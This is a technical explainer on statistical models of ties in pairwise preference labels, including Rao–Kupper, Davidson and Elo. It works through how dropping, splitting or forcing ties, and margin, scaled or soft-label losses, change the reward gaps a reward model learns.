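In listening tests for a model that separates sounds, *SAM Audio* (2025) asked raters to score each output and, as a tie-breaker, to say which one they preferred. Raters agreed more often than with scores alone or preferences alone, and the gap between the two scores grew by about 0.15 points. The wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate, because a rater who has just stated a preference may move the scores apart to match it. The combined form took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for the preference question alone.

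*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared a two-way choice with a five-point scale, using five annotators for each. After a week, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.73 for the two-way choice and 0.76 for the scale. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating an answer exactly is also harder with five options than with two, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

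In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, rather than AI outputs, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs with a tie option. Agreement on the resulting rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Comparisons that allow ties can therefore give consistent rankings, but the study didn't test whether the tie option contributed, because it had no forced-choice version.

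### Raters who avoid ties and raters who overuse them

A developer may worry that a tie button lets raters skip the hard cases, and NVIDIA left it out partly for that reason. The food experiments showed the opposite problem, with most people stating a preference even when there was nothing to prefer. But tasting two chips takes little effort, and someone paid to compare hundreds of long responses has more reason to choose "tie" and move on. Each needless tie leaves the developer with one fewer decisive label.

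If a developer discarded ties, the raters most reluctant to call them would contribute the most noise, even if nobody was careless. If two groups each judged 1,000 equal pairs at the rates Hasegawa and colleagues found, one would record 240 ties and the other 90. Discarding those ties would leave 760 meaningless preferences from the first group and 910 from the second.

Mixing identical or paraphrased pairs in with the ordinary ones could show how readily each rater calls a tie. *Paired preference tests* (2011) describes using identical pairs to find and remove consumers who avoid "no preference", but notes that this greatly reduces the sample. At the 9% rate of "no preference" answers, screening on a single identical pair would remove about nine people in ten. Keeping these raters and allowing for their habits in the analysis would waste less data.

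Separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "can't judge" would make ties easier to interpret. But in the potato chip experiments, people chose "no preference" twice as often when there were extra options for it, so the added buttons might produce more ties. A form could instead show a single tie button and ask for the reason only after a rater selects it.

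## How do the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give ties a probability?

A developer who wants to learn from ties, or to correct for raters who avoid them, needs a formula for how likely a tie is. The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability, because its two win probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians worked on this problem around 1960, mainly with data on food and colours. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, notes that some methods then in use did not let judges declare a tie. Other methods ignored ties or divided them between the two items, evenly or at random.

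### Glenn and David: a threshold for noticing a difference

Glenn and David (1960) started from an older model by Thurstone and Mosteller, in which a judge's impression of an item varies from one tasting or viewing to the next. The perceived gap between two items is the true gap d plus random noise that follows a normal distribution. Thurstone and Mosteller assumed that the judge notices any difference, however small. Glenn and David assumed instead that the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived gap lies between −τ and τ. If d and τ are in units of the noise's standard deviation, then

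P(first wins) = Φ(d − τ) and P(second wins) = Φ(−d − τ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The tie takes whatever probability is left.

*A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties* (Wong, 1960) explains how to recover d and τ from votes. Suppose again that 40 of 100 raters prefer the first response, 20 prefer the second and 40 see no difference. The 40 who see no difference count for both sides, so 80% think the first response is at least as good as the second, and 60% think the second is at least as good as the first. Those shares estimate Φ(τ + d) and Φ(τ − d). Inverting Φ gives τ + d = 0.84 and τ − d = 0.25, so τ is 0.55 and d is 0.29. With more than two items, least squares combines the estimates from all the pairs.

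### Rao and Kupper: the same threshold in the Bradley–Terry model

Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned similarly. They described judges whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences, as Chen and colleagues recount. They added the threshold to the Bradley–Terry model, which can also be written with noise. Suppose the perceived gap is d plus noise from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The probability that this noise falls below x is σ(x). If the first response wins whenever the perceived gap is above zero, it wins with probability σ(d), which is the Bradley–Terry rule.

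With a threshold α, the perceived gap has to exceed α for a win and fall below −α for a loss:

P(win) = P(d + noise > α) = σ(d − α)

P(loss) = P(d + noise < −α) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

The last line equals (ν_RK² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α), where ν_RK = exp(α). When α is zero, ν_RK is 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal responses tie with probability (ν_RK − 1)/(ν_RK + 1), which is one half when ν_RK = 3 (α ≈ 1.10).

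### Davidson: keeping the odds between the two responses

Davidson (1970) started from a rule about choices instead of a picture of perception. Write λ₁ and λ₂ for the strengths of the two responses, meaning the exponentials of their scores. Luce's choice axiom, a principle from mathematical psychology, requires that

P(win)/P(loss) = λ₁/λ₂ = exp(d).

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the Rao–Kupper model does not satisfy this rule. With α = 1.10 and d = 1, its ratio of wins to losses is 4.35, compared with exp(1) ≈ 2.72 under Bradley–Terry.

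Davidson added one more requirement, that the tie probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. By Luce's rule, the win probability is kλ₁ and the loss probability is kλ₂ for some number k. The tie probability is then 2ν_D k√(λ₁λ₂), where ν_D sets how common ties are. All three must add up to 1, which fixes k:

P(win) = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν_D√(λ₁λ₂))

P(loss) = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν_D√(λ₁λ₂))

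P(tie) = 2ν_D√(λ₁λ₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν_D√(λ₁λ₂)).

The geometric mean of λ₁ and λ₂ shrinks relative to their sum as the gap widens, so ties become rarer. With the ordinary average instead, ties would be equally common at every gap.

Equal responses tie with probability ν_D/(1 + ν_D), which is one half when ν_D = 1. Some papers replace the 2ν_D in the formulas above with a single parameter, whose value is therefore twice ν_D for the same tie rate.

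### A worked example

The table applies both models with ν_RK = 3 and ν_D = 1, the values that Chen and colleagues used.

| Reward difference | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| d = 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.142 |
| d = 3 | 0.870, 0.114, 0.016 | 0.668, 0.298, 0.033 |

For Rao–Kupper at d = 1, the win probability is σ(1 − 1.10) = 0.475, the loss probability is σ(−1 − 1.10) = 0.109, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. For Davidson, λ₁ = 2.72 and λ₂ = 1, so the tie's weight is 2 × √2.72 = 3.30. Dividing the weights 2.72, 3.30 and 1 by their sum, 7.02, gives the win, tie and loss probabilities.

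The models agree on equal responses but diverge as the gap grows. At large gaps, the Rao–Kupper tie probability shrinks in proportion to exp(−d), while Davidson's shrinks more slowly, in proportion to exp(−d/2). Scores from the two models aren't directly comparable because d means something different in each. For the 40–40–20 split above, fitting Rao–Kupper gives d = 0.49 and fitting Davidson gives d = 0.69.

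When ν_D is 1, Davidson's model is equivalent to making two independent Bradley–Terry judgments of the same pair, each at half the reward difference d. A response wins if both judgments favour it, and the pair is a tie if they disagree. At d = 1, each judgment favours the first response with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, so both do so with probability 0.39 and they disagree with probability 0.47. If a tie counts as half a win, the first response's expected score is σ(d/2), which has the same form as the expected score in Elo. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that Elo's treatment of draws amounts to Davidson's model at ν_D = 1, so rating chatbots with Elo implicitly assumes that evenly matched ones draw half the time.

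### One scale with two cut-points, or two separate questions

The Rao–Kupper model places the perceived gap on a line with cut-points at −α and α. A larger d shifts the noise curve towards a win. This is an ordered logit, or cumulative logit, model. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, notes that an ordered logit model with three possible answers is the Rao–Kupper model, and that swapping the logistic noise for normal noise gives the Glenn–David model. More cut-points would allow grades such as "slightly better".

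Davidson's model can be split into two parts. The first is the probability that there is a winner at all, which rises as the gap widens. The second is the probability that a given response is the winner if there is one, which follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule. At d = 1, there is a winner with probability 0.53, and that winner is the first response with probability σ(1) = 0.73, so the first response wins with probability 0.53 × 0.73 ≈ 0.387. As *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) points out, the model also has an ordered form, called the adjacent-categories model. In that form, d/2 is added to the log-odds of a win against a tie and to the log-odds of a tie against a loss.

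The two models differ in how a tie button affects the remaining votes. Under Rao–Kupper, the raters who choose "tie" are those who perceived a small gap, and they would have been the least accurate if forced to choose. At d = 1, the better response gets 73% of votes when raters must choose, but 81% of the decisive votes when they can declare a tie. Under Davidson, the button takes votes from both responses in proportion, so the better response's share of decisive votes stays at 73%. A developer could test which prediction holds by giving the same pairs to two groups of raters, only one of which has the button.

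*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) reports that the statistician H. A. David objected to this feature of Davidson's model because draws have no effect on the rating gap between two players. Suppose one response beats another 20 times and loses 10 times. Davidson's model gives a d of 0.69 whether there are no ties or 70. Rao–Kupper gives 0.69 without ties and 0.41 with 70, which seems more sensible, since 70 ties in 100 comparisons suggest that the responses are close.

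The objection is weaker for reward models. It assumes that ν_D is fitted to that one pair, so a high value can account for all the ties. A reward model normally has one ν_D for thousands of pairs. With ν_D fixed at 1, the same 20 wins, 10 losses and 70 ties give d = 0.40, close to the Rao–Kupper estimate.

### Estimating the tie parameter

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores and the tie parameter together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each decisive pair adds −log P(win) to the loss, and each tie adds −log P(tie). The same loss can train a reward model or, as Chen and colleagues showed, a language model through DPO.

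In the best fit of Davidson's model, the expected total number of ties equals the observed total, and each item's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal its observed wins plus half its observed ties (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). If every item meets every other equally often, the model therefore ranks items in the same order as a points system with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν_D.

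Estimating the tie parameter in either model requires data with some ties. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, studied versions of both models that add a small fraction of a win to each side of every compared pair. Yan proved that a unique estimate exists only if the comparisons link all the items together and include at least one tie. Without ties in the data, the best-fitting parameter sets the probability of a tie to zero, which reduces either model to Bradley–Terry. We therefore can't use a forced-choice dataset to estimate how often its raters would have called a tie. The 2008 season of American professional football had a single tie, and Yan's two models gave each team almost the same rating.

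A developer can also fix the parameter in advance. Chen and colleagues did this by assuming that equal items tie half the time, which gives ν_RK = 3 and ν_D = 1. Showing raters some identical or paraphrased pairs would give a better-grounded value. If raters call a share t of those pairs ties, then ν_RK = (1 + t)/(1 − t) and ν_D = t/(1 − t). The 30% of "no preference" answers for identical potato chips would imply much lower values, ν_RK = 1.86 and ν_D = 0.43.

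Estimates from a small pool of raters are less certain than their reported standard errors suggest. Agresti points out that repeated judgments by the same person may be statistically dependent. If an analyst treats them as independent, the scores still converge on the right values as data accumulates, but the standard errors are wrong.

### When raters or prompts differ

Both models use one tie parameter for everyone, but people differ in how often they report ties. When comparing identical juices, Americans answered "no preference" 24% of the time and Japanese participants did so 9% of the time. These rates correspond to α = 0.49 and α = 0.18.

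Pooling such groups distorts the Rao–Kupper scores. Suppose half the raters call 20% of equal pairs ties and the other half call 80% ties. Together they call half of the equal pairs ties, which matches α = 1.10. But at a true difference of 3, the pooled raters call ties 17% of the time, not the predicted 11%, because the second group still calls many ties. If α is held at 1.10, the extra ties lower the estimated difference to 2.6.

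Davidson's model partly avoids this problem. If each group follows it with a different ν_D, the odds of a win against a loss are exp(d) in both groups and therefore in the pooled votes. The decisive votes alone then give the right difference, although a fit to all the votes with a single wrong ν_D does not. Giving each rater a separate threshold solves the problem in either model if the dataset records who gave each label and each rater labelled enough pairs.

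Tang and colleagues found more draws on easy and factual prompts, which causes a similar problem. In both models the tie probability peaks at d = 0, and a single parameter sets that maximum. If the maximum is 35% and raters tie on 48% of the pairs for very easy prompts, no choice of scores can reproduce that rate. The model gets closest by giving all those responses equal scores, which would erase real differences between them.

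A tie parameter that varies with the prompt would avoid this. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, built something similar for a different purpose. They asked a language model how pairs of items, such as cover letters, differed, and treated any feature it didn't mention much like a tie. As in Davidson's model, a wider gap makes a mention more likely, and a Bradley–Terry rule, corrected for presentation order, then picks the stronger item. Each feature has its own baseline rate of being mentioned, and a reward model could similarly use a baseline for each type of prompt.

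The chance of a tie may also depend on how good both items are. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, developed a model for chess, where two strong players may draw more often than two weak ones separated by the same gap. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can't represent this because their tie probabilities depend only on d. They give two excellent responses the same chance of a tie as two terrible ones with the same gap, although raters may well treat the two pairs differently.

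### Which model fits real votes better?

Early tests of single-threshold models gave mixed results. Wong fitted the Glenn–David model to 12 colour experiments and four food studies, using a test that rejects a correct model about one time in ten. The fit was inadequate in six of the colour experiments and one of the food studies, and replacing the normal curve with a sine-based one did not make any of these fits adequate. Agresti analysed 30 secretaries' judgments of five brands of typewriter ribbon. On the original seven-point scale, a model related to Rao–Kupper and one related to Davidson both fitted well, with almost the same error.

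The largest comparison is by Ameli and colleagues, who fitted both models to 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. With one tie parameter each, Rao–Kupper fitted slightly better, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.0095 per vote against 1.0100 for Davidson (lower is better). If the votes are independent, that gap is too large to be due to chance over so many votes, but it matters little in practice because both models gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 36%. The KL divergence between observed and predicted outcome shares was also similar, at 0.0332 for Rao–Kupper and 0.0341 for Davidson.

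Ameli and colleagues report that neither model fitted ties well, with errors above 10% on tie outcomes. They therefore gave each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter by adding contributions from the two chatbots. The table shows the results as they allowed more parameters per chatbot. The errors are root-mean-square differences between predicted and observed vote counts for a pair, with more weight on pairs with more votes. For the last column, they trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest.

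| Tie parameters | Model | Negative log-likelihood | Error on ties, all data | Overall error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in total | Rao–Kupper | 1.0095 | 103.5 | 52.8 |
| One in total | Davidson | 1.0100 | 109.8 | 54.3 |
| One per chatbot | Rao–Kupper | 1.0106 | 99.2 | 57.0 |
| One per chatbot | Davidson | 1.0077 | 90.1 | 37.8 |
| Ten per chatbot | Rao–Kupper | 1.0055 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
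| Ten per chatbot | Davidson | 1.0057 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Twenty per chatbot | Rao–Kupper | 1.0050 | 16.8 | 53.0 |
| Twenty per chatbot | Davidson | 1.0052 | 17.2 | 59.1 |

Letting the tie rate vary between pairs mattered far more than the choice of model. Using ten parameters per chatbot cut the error on ties by more than three quarters. Davidson did clearly better with one parameter per chatbot, and Rao–Kupper did slightly better with other numbers of parameters. With twenty parameters per chatbot, the models had 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs of chatbots and began to overfit. The error kept falling on the training data, but on held-out votes it rose back to about its level with a single parameter.

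The rankings hardly changed across the 30 models that Ameli and colleagues tried, which included Bradley–Terry models that split or ignored ties. The rank correlation between any two models was at least 0.96. A leaderboard operator who only wants the order of the chatbots has little reason to care about the tie model. A reward model's developer has more reason to, because training uses the size of the score differences as well as the order. But the Arena fit gives each chatbot one score, averaged over all its prompts, so it may not show which tie model would fit individual responses better.

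### More than two responses

Raters are sometimes shown three or more responses and allowed to mark several as joint best. The Davidson–Luce model, by Firth and colleagues, extends Davidson's model to this case. Each set of winners gets a weight equal to the geometric mean of its members' strengths, multiplied by a parameter for sets of that size. With three responses, there are seven possible outcomes: three outright wins, three two-way ties and one three-way tie.

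If the three responses are equally strong and the tie parameters are 2 for two-way ties and 3 for three-way ties, the weights are 1 for each outright win, 2 for each two-way tie and 3 for the three-way tie. One response then wins outright a quarter of the time, two tie for the win half the time, and all three tie in the remaining quarter. Among outright wins, the odds between two responses still equal the ratio of their strengths, as in Luce's rule. In a balanced tournament, the model again ranks responses by points, with six for an outright win, three for a two-way tie and two for a three-way tie.

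## What happens to the fitted rewards when ties are dropped, split or forced?

Most reward models use the plain Bradley–Terry rule, which doesn't allow ties. Developers can drop the ties, split each one into half a win for each side (a soft label of 0.5), or avoid them by making raters choose. If we assume raters follow the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, we can calculate how each policy changes the rewards.

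We work out the first response's share of the wins under the policy, then find the reward difference at which Bradley–Terry gives the same share. This difference is the log-odds of that share, and the fitted difference approaches it as the number of labels grows.

### Dropping ties

In Davidson's model, ties don't affect the ratio of wins to losses, so the first response wins a fraction σ(d) of the decisive pairs and the fitted gap is still d. Dropping ties leaves the developer with fewer labels but doesn't bias the fitted gap.

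The Rao–Kupper ratio is different:

σ(d − α)/σ(−d − α) = exp(d) × (1 + ν_RK exp(d))/(ν_RK + exp(d)).

Taking logs gives a fitted gap of

d + log[(1 + ν_RK exp(d))/(ν_RK + exp(d))].

With ν_RK = 3 and d = 1, the second term is log(9.15/5.72) = 0.47, so a true gap of 1 is fitted as 1.47. The gap grows because the dropped votes are the close calls. Small gaps grow by a factor of 2ν_RK/(ν_RK + 1), which is 1.5 here. For large gaps, the excess over the true gap approaches α, which is 1.10 here.

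### Splitting ties or flipping a coin

When the developer splits ties, the first response's share is P(win) + ½P(tie). Raters who must choose produce the same share on average if they flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie.

Davidson's model with ν_D = 1 behaves like two Bradley–Terry judgments at half the gap, so this share is σ(d/2) and every gap is exactly halved.

For the Rao–Kupper model with ν_RK = 3 and d = 1, the share is 0.475 + 0.415/2 = 0.683. The fitted gap is then log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77, about a quarter smaller than d.

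| True gap | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, split or coin flip | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, split or coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.98 | 2.54 |

These figures assume that equal responses tie half the time. If they tie with probability T instead, small gaps under Davidson are multiplied by 1 when ties are dropped and by 1 − T when they are split. Under Rao–Kupper, the factors are 1 + T and 1 − T². If T is 0.3, the share of "no preference" answers in the potato chip experiments, the four factors are 1, 0.7, 1.3 and 0.91. The policy matters less when ties are rarer, because all the factors are then closer to 1.

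Whatever the tie model, splitting ties multiplies the win rate's distance from one half by the share of votes that are decisive. Across pairs of chatbots in Chatbot Arena, Lee found that the 10th percentile of this distance was 0.133 with ties dropped and 0.105 with ties split, which is the drop we would expect if 21% of the votes were ties. Lee calculates that detecting a lead of this size takes 186 judgments with ties dropped and 300 with ties split, but the second figure is too high because the formula is for win-or-lose votes, and half-votes vary less. Correcting for this gives about 237, almost the same as the 236 votes that a developer would have to collect to get 186 decisive ones.

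### When the scale of the rewards matters

Halving every gap leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so it does no harm if the developer only wants to rank them, or to sample several and keep the one with the highest score.

The Rao–Kupper distortions vary with the size of the gap, though, and can change the order of the responses. Suppose response A is better than M by 1.4, M is better than X by 1.4, and B is better than X by 3. Raters never compare A with B. Dropping ties turns each gap of 1.4 into 2.02 and the gap of 3 into 3.98. The fit then places A 4.05 above X and B 3.98 above X, so A ranks above B even though B is better by 0.2.

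If raters compare every pair, the fitted gaps no longer add up. Two steps of 1 become 1.47 each, or 2.94 in total, but a direct gap of 2 becomes 2.80. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a single set of scores can reproduce the log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Otherwise, Bradley–Terry training produces compromise scores that depend on which pairs the developer sampled.

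Xing tested this condition on 15,001 decisive Arena votes between 32 chatbots and rejected it (p = 0.008), though the misfit was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per vote. Dropping Rao–Kupper ties would produce some misfit of this kind, but so would pooling different prompts and voters, which Xing mentions as a possible cause.

Even a uniform rescaling of the rewards matters when training uses a KL penalty. The best policy depends on the rewards only through reward/β, so halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 22,000, and a gap of 0.5 by about 148. Developers who tune β by looking at the results will compensate for the rescaling without noticing, but those who copy β from a project that handled ties differently will get a model that is closer to the reference model, or further from it, than they intended.

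Scale also matters when developers add the scores of several reward models. Suppose one response leads another by 1 on helpfulness and trails it by 1.5 on safety, so it should lose by 0.5 overall. If the developer dropped ties from the helpfulness data but split them in the safety data, and Davidson's model holds with ν_D = 1, the fitted safety deficit shrinks to 0.75 and the less safe response wins by 0.25.

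The same problem can arise within one reward model if some prompts produce more ties than others. Suppose equally good responses tie 48% of the time on easy prompts and 35% of the time on the rest. Under the Davidson model, splitting ties then multiplies small reward gaps by 0.52 on the easy prompts and by 0.65 on the rest. The ranking within each prompt stays the same, but reinforcement learning gets a weaker signal from the easy prompts.

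### Liu, Ge and Zhu on forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the forced-choice result for the Rao–Kupper model at any d. They imagine raters who first judge each pair with a tie option and then have to name a winner for every tie. They assume that these raters choose either side with equal probability. Writing ν for ν_RK, the fitted gap is

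d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−d))/(1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d))].

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so gaps shrink but never reverse. The shrinkage stays below log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 for ν = 3.

The result depends on the assumption that raters who would declare a tie flip a coin when forced to choose. In the Rao–Kupper model, these raters still perceive a gap, but it is below their threshold. If they follow its direction when forced to choose, the first response wins with probability σ(d) and there is no bias. A developer could find out which happens by asking raters to pick a winner in pairs they have just called ties. Coin flips would give a 50 to 50 split, while raters who follow the perceived gap would pick the better response 62% of the time at d = 1 and ν_RK = 3.

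Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, it treats the model's current gap as a shrunken one, solves the formula above for the unshrunken gap, and puts that larger value into the Bradley–Terry loss. As printed, the correction increases the shrinkage. Training brings the value in the loss to the observed log-odds, which is 0.77 for a true gap of 1. If the enlarged gap settles at 0.77, the model's own gap is only about 0.58. Putting the shrunken version of the model's gap into the loss would recover the true value, as would ordinary training followed by stretching the scores.

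The paper's experiments are less conclusive than they look. In a simulation with known rewards and Rao–Kupper raters, a network trained with the tie model came closer to the true reward gaps than one trained on coin-flipped winners, by an average of 0.021 at ν_RK = 2 and 0.035 at ν_RK = 10. This confirms the direction of the bias, at least when the coin-flip assumption is built into the simulation.

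The correction was then tested with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has over 160,000 pairs and no ties. The small Pythia-160M model picked the preferred response in 53.3% of test pairs without the correction and 60.4% with it, at ν_RK = 5. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and stretching the gap between scores doesn't change that, so the gain must come from a side effect on training or from chance. The four accuracies in the paper are all whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test sample as small as 240 pairs. For the larger Pythia-2.8B, the judge models Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b preferred the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they named a winner.

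For the last experiment, Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels, so they used the same two models to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2.2% of the dataset. Those rates seem low given ν_RK = 5, at which equal responses would tie two thirds of the time. They trained Pythia-2.8B with ordinary DPO, which used the original winners, and with a Rao–Kupper version, which used the tie labels. The Rao–Kupper version did better as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it clearly beat ordinary DPO when the data contained only ties.

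DPO normally starts from the reference model, where d is zero for every pair, and Chen and colleagues' formulas show that the tie loss has zero slope there. A model trained only on ties therefore learns nothing and stays identical to the reference model. It clearly beat a model trained on the original winners of those pairs, so the winner labels seem to have done more harm than good.

### Why near-ties should be the most informative pairs

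Bias aside, labels on close pairs are in theory more informative than labels on distant ones. Under Bradley–Terry, the Fisher information that one label carries about the reward difference d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 at d = 0, 0.20 at d = 1 and 0.045 at d = 3. One label on an equal pair is therefore as informative about the reward difference as five or six labels on a pair that differs by 3, where the higher-reward response almost always wins.

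The tie policies also differ in how much Fisher information they lose. In Davidson's model with ν_D known and equal to 1, dropping ties loses nothing at d = 0, because a tie doesn't indicate which response leads. At d = 3 it loses more than half the information, because each tie would have been good evidence that the gap is smaller. Splitting ties and then doubling the fitted gaps loses nothing at any d. Settling ties by coin flip loses exactly half at every d, so a developer who forces a choice would need twice as many pairs for the same precision.

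However, a reward model has to learn what makes responses good in general, not just the gap in one pair. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. The information a label gives about the weights is then σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) multiplied by the squared difference between the two responses' features. Two paraphrases of the same answer are a near-tie with nearly identical features, so their label provides almost no information about the weights. A terse, accurate answer and a thorough one with a small mistake may be just as close in quality but differ more in features, so their label helps the model learn how much weight to give accuracy relative to detail.

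Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs to label, using three open models' responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The best methods maximised the Fisher information of the whole batch. They beat both picking the closest pairs and picking the pairs with the widest predicted gaps, and their results varied less between runs. The labels came from an existing reward model rather than human raters, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people judge close pairs badly.

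### Raters who settle close pairs by length or style

The information argument holds only if raters' errors are random and raters notice the differences that matter. Xing models inattention by multiplying the true gap by an attention factor. If one of two versions of a function contains a subtle bug, the true gap might be 3, but at an attention factor of 0.1 raters choose the working version only 57% of the time, so the pair looks like a near-tie. Its Fisher information scales with the square of the attention factor, so it is about a hundredth of what an attentive rater would provide at the same win rate.

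Response times might help distinguish such pairs from true near-ties. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The judgments took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was widest. This pattern may not carry over to code, because judging bars is much simpler and a rater who overlooks a bug may decide quickly.

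Inattentive raters who guess at random slow learning down, but their errors cancel in the long run. Raters who fall back on length or style cause lasting errors. Suppose raters follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν_RK = 3, must choose, and pick the longer response whenever they would have declared a tie. If d is the longer response's true lead, it loses only when the perceived lead is below −α, where α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so it wins with probability σ(d + α). With more labels, the fitted gap therefore converges to d + 1.10 instead of d. Two equally good responses end up 1.10 apart, and a longer response that is worse by 1 gets a slightly higher fitted reward.

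Most of the length bias is in the near-ties. Length decides half the labels at d = 0 and 11% at d = 3, so a developer who selects close pairs because they are informative also collects more of the bias. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that when language models are the raters, errors that balance out over an ordinary mix of pairs may stop doing so once a developer selects the informative ones.

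The bias can also be undetectable from the labels alone. If raters give every concise or neatly formatted answer the same bonus, the preference log-odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Xing shows that the reward model then includes the bonus in its rewards and fits the labels perfectly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces such biases in reward models to training data in which the preferred and rejected responses differ in style.

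People seem to favour longer responses. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred them until repetition became a problem. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators picked the response designed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, and about two thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length. The responses designed to be better were also usually longer, so some of the apparent preference for length may be sound judgment of quality.

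The evidence that response order affects judgments of close pairs is more direct. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and language models compared the two similar answers. Most favoured whichever answer came first, but they always declared a tie when the answers were identical, so a test with identical pairs would have missed the bias.

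## Do margins, loss weights and soft labels make good use of graded labels?

The plain Bradley–Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" as the same label. Developers have tried three ways of using the grade: subtracting a margin from the reward difference, multiplying the loss by a weight, and replacing the hard label with a soft one. All three require someone to choose a number for each grade by hand.

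### The same pair under three losses

Let d be the winner's lead. Meta's margin loss for Llama 2 is

−log σ(d − m),

where m depends on the grade. The larger of the two sets of margins that Touvron and colleagues tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The gradient weight is σ(m − d). At a lead of 3, a pair with a margin of 3 therefore still pulls with weight 0.5, ten times its weight under the plain loss.

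NVIDIA's scaled loss, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced, puts the number in front:

−m log σ(d),

with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The gradient weight is mσ(−d), as if the model saw each "much better" pair three times.

The soft-label loss is

−t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d).

The gradient of the soft-label loss pushes the lead d toward log[t/(1 − t)], where t is the target probability. The strength of the push is |t − σ(d)|. Afsharrad and colleagues give example targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for Llama 2's four grades, which correspond to leads of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

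Suppose a reward model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser. The table shows the loss and the push on d if the rater chose "slightly better" and if the rater chose the top grade.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.13, up 0.12 | 0.13, up 0.12 |
| Margin (m = 1 or 3) | 0.31, up 0.27 | 1.31, up 0.73 |
| Scaled (m = 1 or 3) | 0.13, up 0.12 | 0.38, up 0.36 |
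| Soft label (t = 0.75 or 0.95) | 0.63, down 0.13 | 0.23, up 0.07 |

Only the soft label lowers d, the winner's lead, because a lead of 2 is too large for a target of 0.75. The other losses keep raising d, however large it already is.

The three methods also treat near-ties differently. Llama 2 sets the margin to 0 for its lowest grade, which leaves the plain loss, so the pair still has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 at d = 0. A soft label of 0.65 keeps the pair but stops pushing the rewards apart once the lead reaches 0.62. Scaling gives a "slightly better" pair a third of the weight of a "much better" one. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, "slightly better" pairs make up about 43% of the training pairs, but with these weights they supply only 20–27% of the total weight. A pair with an overall grade of 0 would get a weight of 0, which is the same as discarding it.

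The losses also settle at different values when labels conflict. Suppose the true gap is 1, so raters prefer the better response 73% of the time, and every label says "slightly better". The plain and scaled losses settle at d = 1, and the margin loss settles at 1.65. The soft-label loss settles at 0.47 because it discounts every label, even though the raters' disagreement has already lowered the win rate. Scaling can also distort the gap if the grade depends on which response the rater prefers. If everyone who prefers the better response says "much better" and everyone who prefers the other says "slightly better", the scaled loss settles at 2.10.

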